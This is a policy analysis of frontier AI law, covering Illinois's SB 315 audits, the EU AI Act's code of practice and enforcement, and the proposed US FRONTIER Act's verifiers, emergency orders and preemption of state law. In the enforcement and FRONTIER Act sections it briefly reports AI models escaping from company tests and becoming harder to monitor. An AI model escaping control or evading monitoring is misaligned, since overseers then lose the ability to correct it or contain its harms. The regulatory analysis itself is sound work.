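There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid matters. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could adopt a similar system fairly easily, since large developers already have to pay the state fees to cover the cost of running the act. Supporters of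 the present rule can answer that an auditor must sign the report and disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, so it would risk its reputation by approving a dishonest developer. But outsiders will see only the redacted version, which may not reveal a careless audit.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The largest developers helped negotiate SB 315 in private, and their staff may well help write the auditing standards that the act leaves open. But capture usually involves big companies supporting expensive rules to keep out small competitors, and this law doesn't fit that pattern very well. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit, and the industry's trade groups fought the requirement.

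The greater danger is that a modest law becomes permanent. Iwry, a commentator, told WTTW News in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that SB 315 was a positive development but a low baseline, which could either lead to stronger rules or get "locked in as the long-term norm". The companies' main reason for supporting the bill is that every state should have the same rules, which will also be an argument against any state that tries to go further.

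## The EU AI Act and its code of practice written by experts

The European Union regulates frontier models through a chapter of its AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2025. American state laws mostly require a developer to publish its safety rules and follow them. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks, and lets a regulator judge whether the developer has done enough. Legislators stated these duties in a few broad sentences, and independent experts supplied the detail in a voluntary code of practice.

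### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The Act calls a developer that puts its model on the EU market a "provider". It defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect that market, through the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

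The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the amended text, sets out two ways for a model to enter this class. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after training reaches that figure or the provider learns that it will. A company that has planned a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

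The provider can use its notification to argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must concern what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company that trains a model on poor data using 2 × 10^25 operations, and gets one far weaker than the leading models, could submit its test scores as evidence. A tiny company with a very capable model could not base its argument on the company's size. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, the model stays in the upper tier.

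On the second route, the Commission itself designates a model, even if the model is below the threshold. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users, as Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one, because the Commission can act on such a model without waiting for a new law. But the model must still be general-purpose, so a system that only designs proteins would fall outside these rules no matter how dangerous it was.

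The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest testing whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

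### Broad duties, detailed code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. The provider must:

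- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

This list is too general for a safety engineer to work from because it doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much, or how many days "undue delay" allows. CSIS notes that legislators chose this flexible arrangement because generative AI was so new. The code of practice fills these gaps, and providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard exists. A company that does not adopt the code has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

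The arrangement lets experts revise technical rules without amending the Act. It also means the European Parliament never voted line by line on Europe's most specific rules on frontier safety, so it matters who wrote them and whom the writers listened to.

### How the experts wrote the code

The Commission opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, copyright holders, academics and campaign groups. It divided the work among four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk identification and assessment, technical mitigation, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation.

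The experts published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. This was reasonable up to a point, since only the providers could say whether a proposed test would work on their systems. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the companies had privileged access and that other participants had far less chance to argue their positions. Outsiders can compare the published drafts but cannot read what companies argued in the workshops.

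Pressure from industry and civil society shaped the list of compulsory risks. In the first draft, the experts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers would have to assess. Industry groups wanted a narrower list. By the third draft, the experts had cut it to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They moved threats to fundamental rights to an optional list. Civil society groups and several members of parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and the final text requires providers to at least look for risks to fundamental rights and society when they identify risks. The protest probably helped restore this requirement, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

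CSIS reports that companies objected that requiring external evaluation went beyond the Act, which allows internal evaluation, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". In the March draft, the experts asked for outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final code requires outside evaluation only of the model, and the company itself then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

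The final text also kept two exceptions. A provider doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception addresses the shortage of evaluators that critics of Illinois's audits complained about, but it also gives companies less reason to search hard for one. The compromise seems to give each side part of what it wanted, although the drafts don't show which company or expert was responsible for which words.

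### Inside the safety and security chapter

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It starts with a framework like those in the state laws, except that the provider must send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

For each model, the provider must first consider the four compulsory risks and search for others. It then works out how each harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

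The provider then sets acceptance criteria. It defines tiers of risk, usually based on what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers it will accept and with what safeguards. For example, one tier might begin where a model can guide an untrained person through making a known virus. The provider must leave a safety margin because tests may miss some of a model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean postponing or restricting the release.

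The provider records all this, including the results of any external evaluation, in a model report to the AI Office and keeps the report up to date after release. The provider must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model once it is on the market, and promise not to sue those who test it in good faith, a protection that SB 53 lacks.

The deadlines for a first incident report depend on the type of harm, according to CSIS:

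| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A cybersecurity breach can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

As under SB 53, the developer sets its own level of acceptable risk. But if that level is inadequate, the AI Office can find that the developer has failed to mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires.

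However, the public may learn less than it does in California. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The code also covers whistleblowers only briefly, mainly in its examples of a healthy risk culture, because a separate EU directive already protects them.

Signing the code may not have required companies to change much. CSIS cites a 2025 report by Oxford researchers who found that companies' published safety frameworks already matched many of the code's measures. This could mean that the experts chose practical rules, or that they asked for little beyond what companies had already promised. The main addition is that a regulator can now check whether companies follow the measures.

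### Who signed and who refused

The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The industry had made the same objection to external evaluation, and Meta extended it to the whole code. The objection has some merit, because legislators did not require outside evaluators and experts effectively added them. But the code is voluntary, so Meta could decline that measure and show that its own methods were adequate.

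Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation. Its choice suggests that the frontier safety measures were not its main objection.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act, but its refusal makes the regulator's job harder. The AI Office can check signatories against a known list of measures, but it must assess every other company's methods from scratch. Signing can also benefit the company, because the Commission can take its commitments into account when it sets a fine.

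In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues found that, of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. They also describe a dispute over whether the EU's rules will change models elsewhere. A company can cheaply write extra documents for European customers and offer less information in other markets. But most of the code's safety measures concern the model itself, and building a safer version only for Europe would be expensive.

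### Sixty scientists with the power to raise an alarm

The Act also gives outside experts a continuing role. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 specialists for two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They advise the AI Office on classifying models, testing them and spotting new risks. Most work at universities, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, as chair.

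The panel's strongest power is to send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class (European Commission's *Article 90*). An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and a majority of members must vote for it (31 if all 60 seats are filled). A third of the members can authorize a request for information from a provider, which helps the panel investigate a suspicion before it has the evidence for an alert.

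After an alert, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model, or designate it as a systemic risk, but it doesn't have to. The panel can formally record a danger in a way officials would find awkward to ignore, but it can't order a company to do anything.

The European panel gives expert evidence a more direct role than any of the American state laws does. It can examine a particular model and trigger a formal decision about it, whereas California's working group made general recommendations and then disbanded.

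Panel members Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard helped lead the drafting of the code. They know better than almost anyone what its measures were meant to achieve, but they may be slower than newcomers to conclude that a measure they wrote has failed. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, which makes financial ties easier to find but doesn't address this possible bias.

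### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission runs cases that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

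The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48 says the 30 companies were answering questions about safety, but Mondaq's account distinguishes the two sets of requests and is probably more reliable.

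The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, including contractors, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Its general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). A member of the public who suspects a developer has neglected a systemic risk therefore cannot file a formal complaint there.

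The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's similar incidents made this routine start a serious test. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

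OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

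The companies have a serious legal defense. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is odd, because a company whose duties began only once a model escaped would have had no obligation to prevent the escape.

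Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release. If a model was already on sale when it escaped from a test, the exclusion for research before release would not apply. For an unreleased model, the Commission could argue that the provider had failed to assess the risks of its internal research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* attributes this approach to people familiar with the matter. No court has settled the question, but this argument is harder to make because the duty depends on a definition that contains the exclusion.

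Bloomberg also reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. A case could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

Several advocacy groups, Stuart Russell and other researchers want the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and the removal of models from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, they warn that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. This is the most useful of their requests, because the AI Office's power to reject weak safety assessments has little effect if it can't identify them.

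### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Any fine under the AI Act goes to public funds. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate law to help victims, the AI Liability Directive, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

The directive would still have required victims to show that somebody was at fault, unlike strict liability, but it would have made two difficult steps easier. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If a victim proved that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, and that the AI's output had caused the damage, the court could in certain cases have presumed that the breach led to the output. The company could then have tried to disprove that link.

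The proposal was a poor fit for frontier models because the Commission had written it before ChatGPT appeared and focused on high-risk uses. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament's research service recommended that legislators extend it to general-purpose AI, but the Commission abandoned the directive before they did so.

The Commission's official reason was that it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that a directive would not have created uniform rules, because each country would have written its own law to implement it. Industry groups called it unnecessary because the EU had just updated its Product Liability Directive to cover software. Companies were also still working out how to comply with the AI Act.

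Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, accused the Commission of favoring large technology companies and leaving everyone else with legal uncertainty. Consumer groups said victims would struggle to prove fault in a system they couldn't inspect. The announcement came during the week of the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation, and some critics suspected American pressure. The timing alone isn't enough to show this, since member states had been unenthusiastic about the directive for years.

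The updated product law is a partial substitute. It imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, and lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect or a causal link in some cases. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, property damage or data loss. If a criminal used a frontier model to shut down a chain of hospitals, an injured patient might have a claim against the developer, provided the model was defective. The hospitals would have to sue for their own losses under national law, where the rules on proving fault vary by country.

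## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers, emergency orders and the override of state law

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would replace most state rules on frontier AI with a single federal system. It would go further than SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 by having government-licensed verifiers judge whether the biggest developers' precautions are good enough, and by letting the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop training or using a model.

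Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It has not reached a vote, and Trahan is already rewriting it.

### Three tiers of developers

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing, revenue and spending. The dollar amounts are totals for the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and must be recalculated on the first day of every month. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

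| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
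| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test covers a start-up that has spent $2 billion on models and earned $60 million, which the state laws' $500 million revenue test would miss. But a developer must meet both the Act's spending test and its revenue test. A laboratory that spends $3 billion before selling anything therefore stays in the lowest tier. An established company that earns $2 billion a year but has spent only $900 million on AI in three years also stays there, although the state laws would impose their heavier duties on it.

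In the copy of the bill on Trahan's website, the compute threshold appears as "10✖26", evidently a typesetting error for 10^26 operations. The printed figure would be 260 operations, which would cover every foundation model. A plain-text version in the same file has 10^26, as does the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

Officials may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but may not lower them. They must review the thresholds at least every two years, aiming to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. Yet if officials found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the act.

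The bill does address one weakness of the state laws, that a poor framework can satisfy them. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The regulations could, for example, bar companies from promising outside testing only "where appropriate".

The FRONTIER Act also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, counting theft of model weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed to OpenAI's escaped models as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

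Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

### How a licensed verifier would work

An independent verification organization (IVO) would need a license from the Under Secretary. Its application would have to include a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check them, how its methods will keep up with the technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

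Congress would leave the definition of independence to regulations, which must cover an IVO's funding sources and staff. That definition will be hard to write because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, so a strict rule could leave very few applicants.

The regulations must also provide for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, who would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licenses. A panel on biological weapons might ask whether an applicant's virology quiz predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory. The Under Secretary can ignore the advice, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. Unlike the EU's scientific panel, these experts would have no power to raise an alert about a specific model.

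Each very large developer hires an IVO, which must report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are adequate. The IVO must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften the wording before officials see it. If the IVO sends the report on 1 March, the developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary its own account, including that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

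The Under Secretary can demand the unredacted version and overrule excessive redactions, which Illinois officials cannot do under SB 315. If new information makes an earlier finding wrong, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

However, no clause clearly requires the developer to follow the recommendations. The listed fines are for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not responding, and a developer that replies that it will not act has still responded. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover circumstances "mandating corrective action", which might be a way to compel developers to act, but the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so it may apply only to them.

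The government's clearest power to force a change begins only when an IVO decides that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to press companies to close gaps earlier (Fathom (2026)). This is the most important change the bill needs, because an IVO that finds a serious but slow-moving problem can only record it.

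### Losing the license

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if technology has made its methods obsolete.

An IVO must also lose its license if the models it verified fail the legal standard. It can keep the license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This gives verifiers a good reason to document problems, but also to recommend every precaution they can think of, which may make the few important ones hard to find.

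An IVO depends on the few developers that choose and pay it, so it faces the same pressure as Illinois's auditors, and the threat of revocation has to outweigh that pressure. For the annual compliance audit, the bill copies Illinois's ban on financial interests and on fees tied to the result. IVOs' judgments matter more, but the bill leaves their conflicts of interest to the regulations. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit agency, would report to Congress each year on the state of this market.

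### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The most natural way to write this down is:

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here B is the model's expected benefit, pᵢ is the probability of catastrophe i and Lᵢ is the harm that catastrophe would do.

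A hypothetical model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits, and its one serious danger is a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, close to what US agencies use in weighing regulations, the pandemic's harm is $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If the IVO puts the chance at 1 in 400 instead, the expected harm is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic that precisely, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions. A developer would prefer to hire the one with the lower estimate.

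Even with perfect estimates, the FRONTIER Act's standard would allow a very useful model to be needlessly dangerous, because it compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. Suppose that a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk in the passing case, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. The model already meets the standard without the safeguard, but negligence law would probably require it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, and this safeguard would cost one-fiftieth of that harm.

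The rule can also be too strict. A company might build a model just to study how deception develops, with tight security and no plans to sell it. The model's direct benefits could be close to zero, and an IVO might then have to fail it over a very small risk.

Congress could fix much of this by also requiring any precaution whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes. As written, the standard at least requires someone outside the company to consider whether the benefits justify the danger, which SB 315 does not.

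Fathom argues that rules fixed in law can't keep pace with AI, whereas competing verifiers can improve their methods while officials remove those whose work fails. That depends on officials being able to recognize failure. A model can fail without causing a disaster, and if a disaster estimated at 1 in 1,000 happens, the estimate may still have been right. The Under Secretary would often have to revoke a license based on a disputed calculation, and the IVO would contest the decision.

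### Whom the victims could sue

A licensed IVO would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. It could be sued only for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, and the plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in federal court. Hospitals that lost money when an attacker shut down their computers could not sue the IVO, even if it had deliberately ignored the danger.

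Some protection is arguably reasonable, because an IVO with a few hundred staff could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and an insurer might refuse to cover it. But the bill protects careless verifiers as well as unlucky ones, so the main penalty for a careless assessment is losing the license.

The bill gives developers no such immunity, and an IVO's approval doesn't protect them from being sued. The bill also imposes no duty of care like the one in SB 1047. Because it preserves laws that apply to everyone, victims could still sue a developer for negligence, and both sides would probably use the IVO's reports as evidence.

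The federal FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory, so its sponsors had no need to offer developers a reward for it. An earlier version of the idea, California's SB 813, relied on voluntary certification. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have had an incentive to seek certification because it gave them a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Ohio legislators also took up independent verification in HB 628.

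### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act without a referral from an IVO, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them.

The process has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
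2. The Secretary issues a final order based on a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer has ten days from receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

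Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks before any judge looked at the reasons. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not reassess how dangerous the model was.

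Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day. Someone who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. For an open-weight model, an order would often come too late, because it doesn't bind people who have already downloaded the weights and are acting independently.

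The wording of the trigger should be revised. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A risk can be present today even if the disaster would be ten years away, so a literal reading would let the Secretary suspend any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but companies and officials would have to plan without knowing how narrowly.

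The bill would also bar anyone in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of each order, publish final orders (with redactions), and withdraw an order once the danger had passed. These rules would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes in the name of safety. They wouldn't help if a Secretary refused to act against a company the administration favored, because no IVO, court or state could issue an order instead.

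### What changed between June and July

Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June and invited comments. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main terms.

| Point | Discussion draft, June | H.R. 9925, July |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier safety, fraud, jobs, education and more | Frontier safety only |
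| Heavier duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Two tiers, by revenue and spending |
| Outside review | Licensed auditors check compliance every six months | Yearly compliance audit; licensed IVOs judge adequacy for the top tier |
| Federal overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $300 million over three years | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
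| Whistleblowers | Protected | No rule |
| State laws displaced | Laws on how developers build AI models | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date |

The sponsors divided one large bill because it would have gone through as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven bills containing most of the rest cleared the House Science Committee in July. Whistleblower protection may have been lost because of this division, not because anyone objected to it.

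Of the changes to the bill, the move from checking compliance to judging adequacy is the most likely to reflect expert influence. In June, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said in July that researchers, experts and civil society advocates had helped produce a better bill, and Fathom thanked the sponsors for accepting improvements "from across the field". The July text also closely follows the model that Fathom promotes.

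This is stronger evidence than resemblance alone, because a sponsor confirmed that outside advice had changed the draft. But neither Peters nor Fathom linked a specific comment to a specific clause, and Fathom had a stake in the result because it was promoting the IVO model.

State lawmakers have had at most partial success. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state law, but the override is permanent.

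### The fight over state laws

Congress can override state law, and the technology industry has asked it to do so for more than a year. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium included no federal safety rules, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a law that replaced state duties with federal ones.

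President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

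He was right about the order's direct effect. A president can have lawyers challenge a state statute in court, but only the Constitution or a valid federal law can override it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made the same argument against each step the administration has taken (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

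However, White House pressure can help stop a state bill even without the legal power to block it. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier safety bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies, and enforce general laws such as negligence law. State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal incident reports and sue developers under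 the federal act.

The clause displaces state duties for every AI developer, including those the federal act doesn't cover. The established company with $2 billion in annual revenue and modest AI spending would no longer have to publish a framework under state law, and federal law would not require one. There may also be a period when neither state nor federal law requires large developers to publish a framework, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while these developers get at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework.

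The list of three areas may also be narrower than the sponsors intended. It covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not a state law that required reasonable care from frontier developers or banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Section 9 might therefore preempt California's mild disclosure law but allow a new SB 1047. Developers would argue that such a law conflicts with the federal system as a whole. They could point out that the clause protecting state rules on the use of AI doesn't extend to substantive duties on model development. A court would have to decide unless Congress made its intent clear.

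The word "new" is also a problem, because a state could argue that SB 53's duties existed before the federal act. However, a ban on states "enforcing" such laws suggests that Congress meant to cover existing laws too.

### One rulebook, or a minimum for every state?

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a debate on 1 December that differing state rules impose heavy costs, especially on small businesses, and may drive some services out of a state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers wants a harmonized national approach and doesn't see preemption as a goal in itself. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from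 faster AI adoption, so the estimate rests mainly on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

These arguments apply much better to the hundreds of other state AI bills than to the three frontier laws, which don't cover small businesses and already resemble one another. Frontier developers' real concern is that the next state law might be different.

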